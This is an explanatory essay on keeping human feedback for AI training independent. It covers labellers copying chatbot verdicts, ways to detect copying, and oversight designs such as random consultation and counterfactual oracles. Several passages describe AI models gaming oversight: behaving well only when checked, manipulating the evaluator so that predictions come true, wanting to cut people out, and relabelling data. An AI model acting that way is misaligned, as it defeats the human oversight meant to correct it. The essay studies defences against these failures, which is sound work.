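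How often this happens is much less clear. Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, who were all anonymous because they had no permission to talk to the press. Two said people had lost work over AI use, and one said it happened "all the time" and that reviewers had caught "tons" of people in a group of thousands. Mercor, which hired two of the three, said it bans language models and removes anyone it confirms has used one. OpenAI gave no detailed reply, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*.

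This is good evidence that the practice exists and that companies punish it, but it doesn't give a rate. "Tons" out of 5,000 people could mean 50 or 500, and either number would include only those who were caught. One contractor said that when colleagues post an example of someone's work and ask whether it is AI, the answer is usually yes, but people post examples that already look suspicious, and those who answer are presumably guessing too.

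New Scientist reported similar accounts in 2026, summarised by HuffPost Greece, from workers it calls Alice, Bob and Carol. Alice said every company she had worked for had clear rules against AI and tried to enforce them, but caught only careless people, because a chatbot will avoid the usual signs of AI use if asked. Bob broke the rule before his employer promoted him to a job that involved catching others. Carol was terrified of losing her income, so she began by having an AI check her work against the guidelines, and then found it easier to put all her work through one. If a labeller did the same, her early verdicts would mostly be her own and her later ones would derive from the AI's, but all of them would be recorded as "human, unaided".

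### How common is it?

Veselovsky and colleagues published a well-known early estimate in 2023. Using a classifier and keystroke logs, they concluded that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, had used a language model to summarise a text. Chatbots are particularly good at summarising, so the estimate is weak evidence about other kinds of work.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, used a more typical task, a survey about drones and privacy that 250 people took in the summer of 2025. They inferred AI use largely from copying and pasting. The rate was over 80% on Mechanical Turk but under 10% on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research. They simply asked one Prolific group not to use AI, and nobody in that group appeared to have used it. But each group had only about 50 people, and Xu and Malkin could not confirm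 that any particular answer came from an AI.

The newest figures come from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, all of whom used ChatGPT at least weekly, with their records of completed studies. A language model classified the chats that took place during a study by whether ChatGPT's output had contributed to a response. By this measure, ChatGPT contributed to 7,100 of 712,930 submissions (1.0%), with no detectable increase between December 2022 and February 2026.

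Of these workers, 68% had used AI on a study at some point, but few did it often. Twenty-one people, about 5% of the group, made 64% of the assisted submissions. Without them, the rate of assisted submissions would have been 0.4%.

Asking workers whether they used AI would have been misleading. Sehgal and colleagues surveyed 2,500 other people on Prolific, and 11% of those asked directly said they had ever used AI on a study. An indirect method that hides each person's answer gave 14%. But 63% of the people surveyed used ChatGPT weekly. If 68% of those had used it on a study, as in the observed group, the true figure would be at least 43%. The two groups may differ in relevant ways, but most AI use probably went unreported.

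The 1% rate might not carry over to contractors who work for AI developers. Sehgal and colleagues found more AI use in longer and better-paid studies, and some of the contractors' assignments reportedly pay over $50 an hour. Contractors also risk losing their jobs, whereas Prolific workers risked little. The researchers running the studies paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision and chats showing that the instructions banned AI. The rate for Prolific is also uncertain. It could be too low because three-quarters of the workers regularly used other AI services, whose histories Sehgal and colleagues didn't collect, but choosing weekly ChatGPT users probably pushed it up.

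Researchers also disagree about how common AI use is in surveys generally. In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood showed that an AI system could complete surveys by itself and pass nearly all the usual checks for inattentive respondents, but he did not establish how many respondents were using one. Westwood and Frederick argued in 2026 that contamination was already "real and substantial", and projected that AI help with 4.4% of responses would inflate one result by 2.3 percentage points. Rothschild and colleagues then questioned their evidence. Sehgal and colleagues side with the sceptics on how common AI use is at present, since their own rate is less than a quarter of the 4.4% in that projection. They also cite a 2026 estimate that AI agents working without human involvement make up at most 1% of respondents on most platforms.

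### Why a choice is harder to check than a paragraph

A preference label is a single choice between two answers, so it carries at most one bit of information and lacks the recognisable style that word choices may give a paragraph. Of the signs that OpenAI's reviewers look for, only speed applies to a bare choice. Developers can also ask for a written explanation, but a labeller can have a chatbot write that too and tell it to avoid signs of AI writing, such as em dashes.

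Even with prose, it is hard to tell whether a person or an AI wrote it. Xu and Malkin review studies in which people did only slightly better than chance at recognising AI-written text, and in which automatic detectors were unreliable. They had more success detecting AI use from behaviour, because many people who used AI pasted its answers into the survey. Pasting won't reveal a labeller who copies a chatbot's verdict, because she has no text to paste. She does have to give the chatbot the two answers she is comparing. The labelling page can record that she copied them, but not that she photographed the screen.

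Sehgal and colleagues found that 53% of the assisted submissions involved help with choices, ratings or exact answers. Prolific's detector does not check those answers, because it screens only open-ended questions.

A long series of labels gives developers more evidence about whether a labeller copied from a model. Suppose a labeller working alone agrees with a certain model on 70% of pairs, and someone who copies it agrees on 95%, rather than 100%, because the model can give different answers when asked twice. Over 100 pairs, that difference is far too large to be chance. But a labeller who copies only a fifth of her verdicts would agree on 75%, and chance alone often moves the figure by five points. A skilled pharmacist might also agree with a good model on 95% of pairs because both are right. Unless developers know how often she would agree without help, they can't treat high agreement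 as evidence of copying.

One way around this is to plant test questions aimed at AI systems, as Xu and Malkin recommend. For preference labels, these could be pairs on which popular models choose wrongly and people rarely do. Say a labeller sees ten such pairs, and honest people get each one wrong 10% of the time. An honest labeller would miss five or more only about once in 600 tries, while someone who copied a model's verdict on a random 40% of pairs would do so about half the time. Suitable pairs are hard to find, though, and become rarer as models improve.

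### Comparing labellers with one another

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a check that needs neither planted questions nor correct answers. It belongs to a family of methods called peer prediction, which score people by how well their answers match those of others. The usual versions fail if many people copy the same AI, because copiers agree with one another. Zhang and colleagues therefore look for agreement that the AI's answers can't explain. For preference labels, it works like this:

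1. The developers have a popular model judge the pairs themselves.
2. They put the pairs where the model chose A in one group and those where it chose B in another.
3. For each pair that a labeller judged, they pick a second person who judged it too. The labeller gains a point if the two verdicts match.
4. They pick a different pair from the same group that the second person also judged. The labeller loses a point if her verdict on the original pair matches the second person's verdict on this one.
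5. They average the results, giving each group its proper weight.

The subtraction in the fourth step removes agreement that doesn't depend on the particular pair. If two people both choose A whenever the model does, their verdicts match just as often on different pairs as on the same pair, and the points cancel.

Here is an example for the group where the model chose A. Suppose most people would prefer A on 80% of these pairs and B on the other 20%. A careful labeller gives the majority's preference 90% of the time, and careful labellers err independently. We compare four labellers with a careful colleague:

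| Labeller | Matches on the same pair | Matches on different pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 82% | 62% | 0.20 |
| Always copies the model | 74% | 74% | 0 |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Copies on a random 40% of pairs, careful on the rest | 79% | 67% | 0.12 |

Counting how often labellers agree would work only while copying was rare. Two copiers agree on every pair, so if more than about 24% of the workforce copied, a copier would agree with the average colleague more often than a careful labeller would. Under the new method, a copier's score stays at zero no matter how many others copy.

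But copying and poor judgement can produce the same score. The labeller who copies 40% of her verdicts gets 0.12, and so does an honest labeller who gives the majority's preference 74% of the time instead of 90%. Someone with unusual tastes could also get a low score, and an honest labeller who always happened to agree with the model would score zero.

The method assumes that at least two people judge each pair, that the pairs are similar enough to compare with one another, and that human judgement is the standard of a good answer. Most importantly, it assumes that, even after the developers account for their model's verdicts, two careful people's judgements have more in common than a person's judgement and a copied AI verdict, or two copied AI verdicts.

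Zhang and colleagues tested that last condition on two sets of real labels. Workers on Mechanical Turk had judged whether 3,459 social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic, and people on Prolific had compared the answers of two AI systems on 10,461 questions. Five language models supplied the AI labels. The condition generally held when the developers' labels and the copied ones came from the same model, but it could fail when the models differed, because the copied labels then often shared more with human judgements than the developers' labels could explain.

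The researchers then replaced some labellers with simulated cheaters. Some copied GPT-4, some answered at random, and some usually gave the most common label. The table shows the chance that a real labeller scored higher than a cheater, where guessing would give 0.50. The developers' labels also came from GPT-4. The older column gives the best result from four simpler methods.

| What the labellers judged | Best simpler method | Zhang and colleagues' method |
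|---|---|---|
| Hatefulness | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensiveness | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxicity | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Which AI answer is better | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The new method was clearly better only on preferences, which matter most here. It was also more dependable on them, scoring at least 0.77 in nine out of ten trials, while every simpler method scored 0.45 or less, which is worse than guessing, in its worst tenth. Developers don't need to label everything themselves, since a model's verdicts on half of the questions were usually enough to beat the same method without AI labels.

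Still, 0.85 is too low to justify dismissing people. If the scores of honest labellers and cheaters follow bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that wrongly flags 10% of honest people would catch about 57% of cheaters. In a workforce of 1,000 with 50 cheaters, it would flag about 29 cheaters and 95 honest people. Developers could use the scores to decide whose work to examine more closely, or how much to trust a dataset as a whole.

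### Which copying would escape?

The guarantee covers only what Zhang and colleagues call naive strategies. For example, a labeller might copy the AI on some pairs and judge the rest honestly, choosing which pairs to copy without regard to her own opinion of them. They regard anything else as complicated and unlikely, more like malice than laziness. In one of their examples of a non-naive strategy, a labeller works out her own answer, looks up the AI's, and reports "yes" if either is "yes". They prove that strategies like this can sometimes score higher than honest work.

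However, the guarantee doesn't cover a strategy that seems quite ordinary, in which a labeller judges the easy pairs herself and asks a chatbot about the ones she is unsure of. She and her colleagues would often have disagreed on the hard pairs anyway, so copying the chatbot's answers on those would lower her score only a little. But developers most need a human check on the AI for the hard pairs.

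If ten labellers all copy a model that the developers haven't tried, their shared answers can look like agreement between people. Zhang and colleagues suggest scoring everyone against several models and keeping each person's lowest score, but this still depends on including the model the cheaters copied. If every cheater used a different model, the simpler methods would do well, because each cheater's answers would differ noticeably from everyone else's.

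The check also gets weaker as AI improves. If the model in the example above matched the majority's preference on 98% of pairs instead of 80%, the careful labeller's score would fall from 0.20 to about 0.025. She would have to judge roughly 1,300 pairs before developers could confidently distinguish her score from zero. When a model is that good, most human disagreement with it is error, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the method could then reward people for making the same mistakes.

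### What other safeguards prove

Instead of examining verdicts, developers can control or record the circumstances in which people give them. These measures establish different things.

| Safeguard | Was a person present? | Does the account belong to a real person? | Was the verdict theirs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised workplace | Yes | Yes, if staff check identities | Probably, if nobody can reach an AI |
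| Random screenshots | Not established | Not established | Only some copying is visible |
| Identity or personhood credential | Only when presented | Yes | Not established |
| Signed record | Not established | Only if someone has checked who holds the key | Not established |

Bob's job included looking through screenshots that software took at random moments. He found ChatGPT open in other tabs or minimised, and even folders on people's desktops whose names showed they were using it. This can work well against copying on the same computer, but it can't detect a chatbot used on a phone. If a chatbot is visible on the screen for ten seconds in every five minutes, a single screenshot has only a 3% chance of catching it, but 48 screenshots over an eight-hour day have an 80% chance of doing so at least once.

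In a supervised workplace, staff can see who is working and keep out phones and other devices that reach an AI. Such a workplace is expensive, but developers could use a small one to estimate how often remote labellers copy an AI's verdicts. Suppose supervised labellers agree with an AI judge on 70% of pairs and remote labellers agree with it on 79% of the same pairs. If the two groups are equally skilled, copying is random and every copied verdict matches the judge's, about 30% of the remote verdicts are copies. With 1,000 verdicts from each group, the 95% range is roughly 17% to 43%, and wider if each person gives many of the verdicts. The estimate doesn't identify who copied, and it depends on which model they copied. If copied verdicts matched the judge's on only 85% of pairs, the same figures would mean that 60% of the remote verdicts were copies. Supervision also doesn't change what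 labellers absorbed from an AI before they arrived.

Credentials guard against a different threat, fake accounts. An identity check ties an account to a named person, while a personhood credential is a digital token that shows its holder is a real person without revealing which one. If each person can get only one credential, nobody can run fifty accounts, and an AI agent can't sign up by itself. But Alice, Bob and Carol were real people doing paid work, so all three would have passed. A person can also pass the check and then lend the account to someone else or to an AI agent.

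A signed record protects a label after it is created. The labeller's device combines the verdict with a secret key to produce a digital signature, which no longer matches if anyone changes the verdict. This would help if developers feared that someone, or an AI system with access to the dataset, might relabel AI verdicts as human ones. The signature shows that somebody with the key approved the verdict, but not that they reached it themselves, because a labeller can also sign a verdict she copied.

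### Verdicts that are wrong on purpose

Even perfect proof that no AI was involved wouldn't show that a verdict was honest. Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had trained models for several AI companies and sometimes deliberately picked the worst answer to sabotage the training, and at other times paid no attention and chose at random. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of others were rating answers too. But International Business Times Australia quotes the contractor as adding that "it does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse."

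The source label "human, unaided" would be correct for all of these choices. To pick the worse answer on purpose, the contractor had to assess both answers, so the assessment was authentic even though the reported choice contradicted it. The random choices involved no assessment by anyone, so they are neither authentic nor derivative.

The contractor's doubt is reasonable if few people behave this way. If one labeller in 300 reverses every verdict and all 300 do the same amount of work, a third of one per cent of the labels are reversed. The effect on particular pairs can be much larger. If five independent labellers are each right 75% of the time, their majority verdict is right about 90% of the time. That falls to 79% if one of the five reverses every verdict, and to 84% if one clicks at random.

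Comparing labellers would expose a consistent saboteur more easily than someone who copies an AI. In the earlier example, a careful labeller who always reported the opposite of her real verdict would score −0.20, well below the zero that copiers get. If she reversed her verdicts on only a random half of the pairs, she would score zero, and the developers couldn't tell her from a copier.

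## How can human judgements be kept independent of the AI they oversee?

Developers have trouble detecting copied verdicts after labellers enter them, so it helps to organise the work to reduce the AI's influence on labellers. The simplest way is to have labellers judge before they see the AI's verdict.

### Judging before looking

For the warfarin question, the labeller would read both answers and record "A" before learning that the AI prefers B. She could then keep or change her verdict, and the developers would store both versions. The first verdict is authentic, provided she hasn't consulted another chatbot. The second is assisted, and if it differs from the first, seeing the AI's output probably changed her mind.

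The first verdict is the right one for checking the AI or correcting its average, while the second may be better for deciding what to do. Storing both lets researchers measure how well people use advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) points out that researchers can use a person's prediction from before the advice to calculate how accurate the best combination of person and AI would be, and then compare people's actual decisions with that.

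*DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes a tool for reviewing documents such as grant proposals and research papers. Reviewers must finish their own evaluation before they can see the AI's. The tool then shows the two side by side, with the AI's reasons and the passages it relied on, and logs what the reviewers do. But the demonstration covered the review of a single paper and didn't test whether judging first changed anyone's verdict.

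Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and said which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's results together with the X-ray. The other eight made a provisional diagnosis first and could revise it after seeing the AI's results.

The radiologists' final diagnoses matched the AI's 91% of the time when they saw its results immediately and 89% when they judged first. The gap looks small partly because most findings were absent from most X-rays, so the radiologists and the AI agreed on them. When the AI flagged a finding as present, the radiologists reported it 71% of the time if they saw the AI's results immediately and 65% if they judged first.

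The AI flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60%, which allows a neater test of the flag's effect. Findings just above and just below 60% should look about equally likely to a radiologist, so a sudden jump at that point is probably due to the flag. The estimated jump was 24 percentage points for radiologists who saw the AI's results immediately and 11 points for those who judged first.

The radiologists who judged first were 90% accurate overall, compared with 91% for the other group, a difference too small for the experiment to detect. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. On the findings with the most trustworthy reference answers, the radiologists who judged first were more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%).

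But those who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, or about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with the AI, even though it was more accurate than they were. People can anchor on their own first answer as well as on an AI's.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 70 physicians worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4 that compared its reasoning with theirs and criticised both. Those who answered first averaged 75% before seeing the AI's analysis and 82% after. Those who used the AI from the start averaged 85%. The three-point difference between the final scores is not statistically reliable, but on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the group that used the AI from the start did reliably better, by about nine points. So judging first can make people's final answers less accurate when the AI is good.

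The physicians' answers also influenced the AI's. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the chat, and the AI was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time in this group. When the AI went first, its list included all three of the diagnoses physicians had reached alone only 3% of the time. Developers who want two independent verdicts should therefore also get the AI's before it sees the person's.

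Judging first doesn't always reduce people's deference, either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews experiments on "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they can accept an AI's recommendation, for instance by having them commit to an answer. In one-off decisions, it reduced over-reliance more dependably than explanations did. But three such interventions failed in a study of 373 people judging how likely psychiatric patients were to become violent.

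Even when it works, judging first protects a verdict only from the AI's opinion of the same case. It doesn't prevent the gradual drift that Glickman and Sharot measured, and it saves no labour because every item still needs a full human verdict.

### Consulting people at random

Paul Christiano, who also helped to develop amplification and debate, proposed a way to use much less human time. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, lists a recommended grant of $50,000 for his project on "counterfactual human oversight". Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* sets out the procedure:

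1. Whenever the AI needs human feedback, it makes a random draw that comes up "consult" in a small share of cases. Christiano's example is 0.001%.
2. If the draw comes up "consult", a person reviews the case and gives feedback, possibly long after the decision.
3. In every case, the AI predicts what the person would say if consulted, and acts on that prediction.

Because so few cases need a person, the reviewer can spend hours on a decision that the AI made in seconds. Christiano suggests that a group, or even a whole democracy, could do the reviewing. He argues that people should still review some cases, because the AI can learn from their verdicts and people who never review anything forget how.

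Suppose a chatbot drafts 100,000 answers to medication questions in a month and sends only those it predicts the labeller would approve. She then judges 1,000 drafts chosen at random from all 100,000, without seeing the predictions. At ten minutes each, this takes about 167 hours, compared with about 16,700 hours for all of them.

If she disagrees with 30 of the 1,000 predictions, the estimated error rate is 3%, with a 95% range of about 1.9% to 4.1%, so the AI probably made between 1,900 and 4,100 wrong predictions that month. She has seen 30 of them, and the AI acted on the rest. The developers can add her 1,000 verdicts to the training data, which should reduce the error rate next month.

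This resembles ordinary training on labelled data, as Christiano acknowledges in Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, but here any real case may become a training case, and cases are drawn for review after the AI has decided. If the AI can't predict which cases will be drawn, it can't find and exploit a difference between them and the rest. An AI that behaves well on the reviewed cases must then behave equally well, on average, on the others. If reviews took place only on weekdays, an AI could learn to behave well only on those days.

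The guarantee concerns human approval, so it can't correct the labeller's mistakes. She has to read the AI's draft to judge it, and if confident, friendly drafts mislead her, the AI will learn to predict that she approves of them. Christiano also doesn't claim that the method would restrain an AI that wanted to cut people out. He thinks any kind of oversight has to prevent this from happening or leave the AI with no motive to try.

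### Scoring only the predictions that nobody reads

A prediction can also change the verdict it is supposed to predict. Suppose a labeller judging a set of close pairs on her own would pick B 60% of the time. If she first reads a persuasive case for B, she picks B 80% of the time, and if she first reads a persuasive case for A, she picks A 90% of the time. An AI that earns a point whenever its prediction matches her verdict does best by always predicting A and arguing for it, even though she would usually choose B on her own.

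An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. Armstrong and O'Rorke's counterfactual oracle removes the incentive to influence people through those answers. In a small random share of cases, the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone and later scores it against what happened. In all other cases, people read the answer, but the oracle receives no score. Its best strategy is therefore to answer as if nobody will read its answers.

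In labelling, this means the AI is scored only on pairs that the labeller judged without seeing its prediction. For the close pairs above, the AI would now do best by predicting B, which is right 60% of the time. It gains nothing from making the predictions she does see persuasive, because those aren't scored.

Christiano asked whether the design needs a reward, or whether a model that learns to continue a sequence would do. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, answers that such a predictor is enough, as long as it learns only from the cases in which nobody read its answer.

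However, *Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that the design makes an oracle safer only to the extent that it makes the oracle ignore the consequences of its answers. This depends partly on how the model internally represents the imagined case, which the scoring rule doesn't determine. Several oracles can also interfere with one another. If one company hides its AI's prediction but the labeller reads one from another company's AI, her verdict isn't independent of AI predictions. Each AI may then learn to predict the other's influence. To prevent this, the companies would need to hide their AIs' answers in the same cases.

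Random consultation prevents an AI from behaving well only when someone is checking, while the counterfactual oracle prevents it from gaining by changing the verdict it predicts. However, nobody benefits from the oracle's answers in the cases where it is scored.

Neither method works well for mistakes that are both rare and irreversible. If five of the 100,000 medication answers would cause a fatal bleed, a 1% sample has only a 5% chance of including any of them. A type of mistake has to occur about 300 times before the sample has a 95% chance of catching one. The labeller may also review an answer after the chatbot has sent it. The oracle has the same difficulty, since it is rarely scored on a rare type of event. When it is scored, nobody reads its answer, so nobody would be warned if it correctly predicted a disaster.

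Larger penalties could partly make up for the low chance of detection. *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes a penalty inversely proportional to that chance. If reviewers catch 1% of forbidden actions and each forbidden action earns the AI one point, the penalty must exceed 100 points. This could discourage an AI from actions it knows are forbidden, but it wouldn't prevent honest mistakes or undo the harm. Developers would need a reliable way to recognise irreversible actions and someone to approve each one in advance.

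### Asking only what people can judge alone

Hiding the AI's verdict does little if the labeller can't judge the question without help. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, address this by asking an easier question. For example, a cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be sure that the patient doesn't have heart disease.

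Suppose a question has five possible answers, each from a different medical field, and exactly one is correct. The developers choose one of the five at random and ask a specialist in that field whether it is correct. If she says yes, they have the answer; if she says no, they have a complementary label, which is a record that this option is wrong. She doesn't need to see the AI's answer or know the right one.

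These labels are enough to estimate the AI's accuracy, A. Let K be the number of options and q the share of complementary labels for which the AI did not choose the option the specialist ruled out.

- If the AI's answer is right, it can't be the option that the specialist ruled out.
- If its answer is wrong, it is one of K − 1 wrong options. The specialist is equally likely to have ruled out any of these, so there is a 1 in K − 1 chance that she ruled out the AI's answer.

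The AI's answer therefore matches the ruled-out option with probability

1 − q = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

which rearranges to

A = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

With five options, the formula is A = 4q − 3. If the AI avoided the ruled-out option on 950 of 1,000 questions, q is 0.95 and its estimated accuracy is 80%. An AI that guessed at random would avoid that option 80% of the time, and the formula correctly gives an accuracy of 20%.

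A complementary label contains much less information than a full answer. In this example, 1,000 of them give a margin of about 5.4 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points for 1,000 full answers. Developers would need 4,750 complementary labels to match the 1,000 full answers. However, to collect 1,000 complementary labels they would ask about 1,250 questions, and about 250 specialists would say yes, which counts as a full answer. Combining both types, as Yin and colleagues recommend, reduces the margin to about 3.7 points.

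The formula depends on the developers choosing the ruled-out option at random. If specialists chose it, they would probably pick the most obviously wrong option, which the AI would usually avoid too. Suppose that, as a result, only 10% of the AI's wrong answers matched the ruled-out option, instead of 25%. An AI with 80% accuracy would then avoid the ruled-out option on 98% of questions, and the formula would give its accuracy as 92%.

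Specialists' mistakes also matter more than usual, because the formula multiplies any error in q by four. If specialists failed to recognise the correct answer as theirs in one case in ten, the same AI would appear right only about 73% of the time.

Yin and colleagues tested the method by generating complementary labels from datasets with known answers, so no specialists took part. On medical abstracts, the complementary labels gave an estimated accuracy of 68.8%, and ordinary labels gave 70.4%. On a small set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, complementary labels gave an imprecise estimate of 10.8%, with a standard deviation averaging 16 points, and ordinary labels gave 19.4%. The researchers also used complementary labels to choose between designs for AI agents on three benchmarks, and the chosen designs outperformed hand-built ones.

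The method requires multiple-choice questions. Some open-ended problems fit that form, such as finding a software fault. The engineers for each component can say whether the fault is in theirs. But it is hard to see how the choice between two sixty-page reviews would fit. The method also estimates only an average, so it doesn't identify which of the AI's answers are wrong unless a specialist happens to rule one out.

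### Allowing for what the evaluator believed

Developers could also accept influenced judgements and try to correct for the influence. In a well-known failure, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Some approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked like a grasp from the camera's position. Ordinary training credits that approval to what the hand actually did. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose crediting it to what the evaluator believed the hand did. If developers know that an evaluator thought the hand had grasped the ball, her approval is good evidence that she wants it grasped.

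Their method describes behaviour by its features, such as whether an answer is accurate or friendly, and assumes that a person's rating adds up the value of each feature:

rating = sum of (how strongly she believes each feature is present × its value to her)

Say the labeller gives 5 points to an answer she believes is accurate and friendly, and 1 point to another she believes is friendly but inaccurate. Friendliness is then worth 1 point to her and accuracy 4. If an AI wrongly convinced her that the first answer was accurate, the developers can work out that the answer should score 1, without asking her again.

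This works only if her beliefs vary enough. If she believed that every answer was both accurate and friendly, the developers would learn that the two features together are worth 5 points, but not how much each is worth. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs cover, in a mathematical sense, every combination of features that can occur.

The method also assumes that developers know what the evaluator believed and which features were present. The second assumption is harder to meet in oversight, because developers who knew whether a sixty-page review was accurate wouldn't need her to judge it. Lang and Forré relax the requirement for an exact model of her beliefs. A broader model is enough if it can represent every set of values and ratings that her real beliefs allow, and if the ratings are varied enough to determine its unknowns. They suggest building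 such a model from the internal features of a large AI model. The work is theoretical, and developers would still have to trust the AI model that supplied the features.

The correction also applies only to beliefs, not values. If an AI had gradually persuaded the labeller that friendliness matters more than accuracy, the method would treat her new values as her own. If she copied the AI's verdict, her rating would reveal little about her values.

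### Recording more than "human" or "AI"

Any of these corrections is easier if developers know what the labeller saw and when. For the warfarin pair, a fuller source label might look like this:

| What the developers record | Example |
|---|---|
| First verdict | A, before any AI output |
| What she saw next | A warfarin leaflet, then "B is better" |
| Where it came from | The model and version that fetched the leaflet, and the version and full instructions of the AI judge |
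| Final verdict | B |
| Why she judged this pair | Random 1% audit |
| Qualifications | Pharmacist |

*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) recommends much of this for medicine, where AI judges increasingly grade the work of other AI systems. In the paper's example, an AI writes up a patient's visit and leaves out the advice to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. The judge's criteria don't mention follow-up advice, so the note passes. If the developers then train the AI on the judge's verdicts, it may leave out such advice more often.

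They want a report on each judge to include its model version and full instructions, what the human reviewers could see, the reviewers' qualifications and original ratings, and the source of each training label. The instructions can greatly affect the judge's decisions. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of three commercial note-writing systems in which changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

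They also recommend that clinicians make their first ratings without seeing the judge's score or one another's ratings. Clinicians should then review a random sample of the cases the judge did not flag. If the developers normally send only disagreements for further review, they should add a random sample of agreements, because both sides may have made the same mistake. The reviewers should not know the judge's verdict. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study of breast X-rays in which wrong AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists.

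Random audits can still miss rare failures. In one of their constructed examples, a judge disagrees with clinicians on ten of 100 notes, passing five unsafe notes and failing five safe ones. The judge agrees with clinicians on 90% of the notes, but it has caught 45 of the unsafe ones if there are 50 and none if there are only five. They therefore recommend additional samples of high-risk cases, which developers should analyse separately from the random ones.

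Their most ambitious proposal is to test directly whether an AI judge's labels can replace clinicians'. Developers would train two models, one on clinicians' labels and the other on the judge's, keeping the base model, cases, number of labels, training method and computing power the same. Assessors who didn't know which model was which would then compare them on measures of clinical quality that don't depend on the judge. The judge-trained model would pass if it were worse by no more than a margin fixed in advance on clinical grounds.

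Abou Mrad and colleagues found no study that had made such a comparison prospectively. The closest compared physician-revised scoring criteria with software-drafted ones, and only on benchmarks. They also say the feasibility and benefits of their requirements still need testing. Hospitals that buy a finished model can't run the comparison, so they would have to ask the vendor where its labels came from.

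Contamination could make this test too easy to pass. Suppose training on the judge's labels really lowers clinical quality by five points, the margin is four, and quality falls in proportion to the share of labels that come from the judge. If clinicians had copied 40% of their labels from the judge, the clinician-trained model would lose two points. The gap would shrink to three, within the margin, and the developers would wrongly conclude that the judge could replace clinicians.

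### Comparing and combining the designs

| Design | What it assures | Cost in accuracy or labour |
|---|---|---|
| Judging first | A verdict from before the person saw the AI's | A full human verdict on every item; little or no measured loss in overall accuracy, but a loss on key decisions in one trial |
| Random consultation | An AI that can't behave well only when checked | Little labour, but nobody catches most individual mistakes |
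| Counterfactual oracle | No reward for changing the verdict that the AI predicts | Nobody can use the answers in the scored cases |
| Partitioned supervision | An accuracy estimate from questions that specialists can answer alone | Several times as many labels for the same precision |
| Belief modelling | Credit for what the evaluator thought she was approving, if the model of her beliefs is right | Unknown, since nobody has tested it in practice |
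| Detailed source records | Evidence of what help the person had, and when | Little labour for the logging, more for the blind reviews and audits |

Developers can combine several of these methods. In the medication example, the labeller could judge the random 1% of drafts before seeing the AI's predictions, and the AI could learn only from those first verdicts. She could then read the evidence behind each prediction and give a second verdict, which the developers would store separately. The first verdicts would show how often the AI's predictions differ from her unaided judgement, and the second would show how often the evidence changes her mind. If reading the evidence took another five minutes per draft, the review would take 250 hours a month instead of 167.
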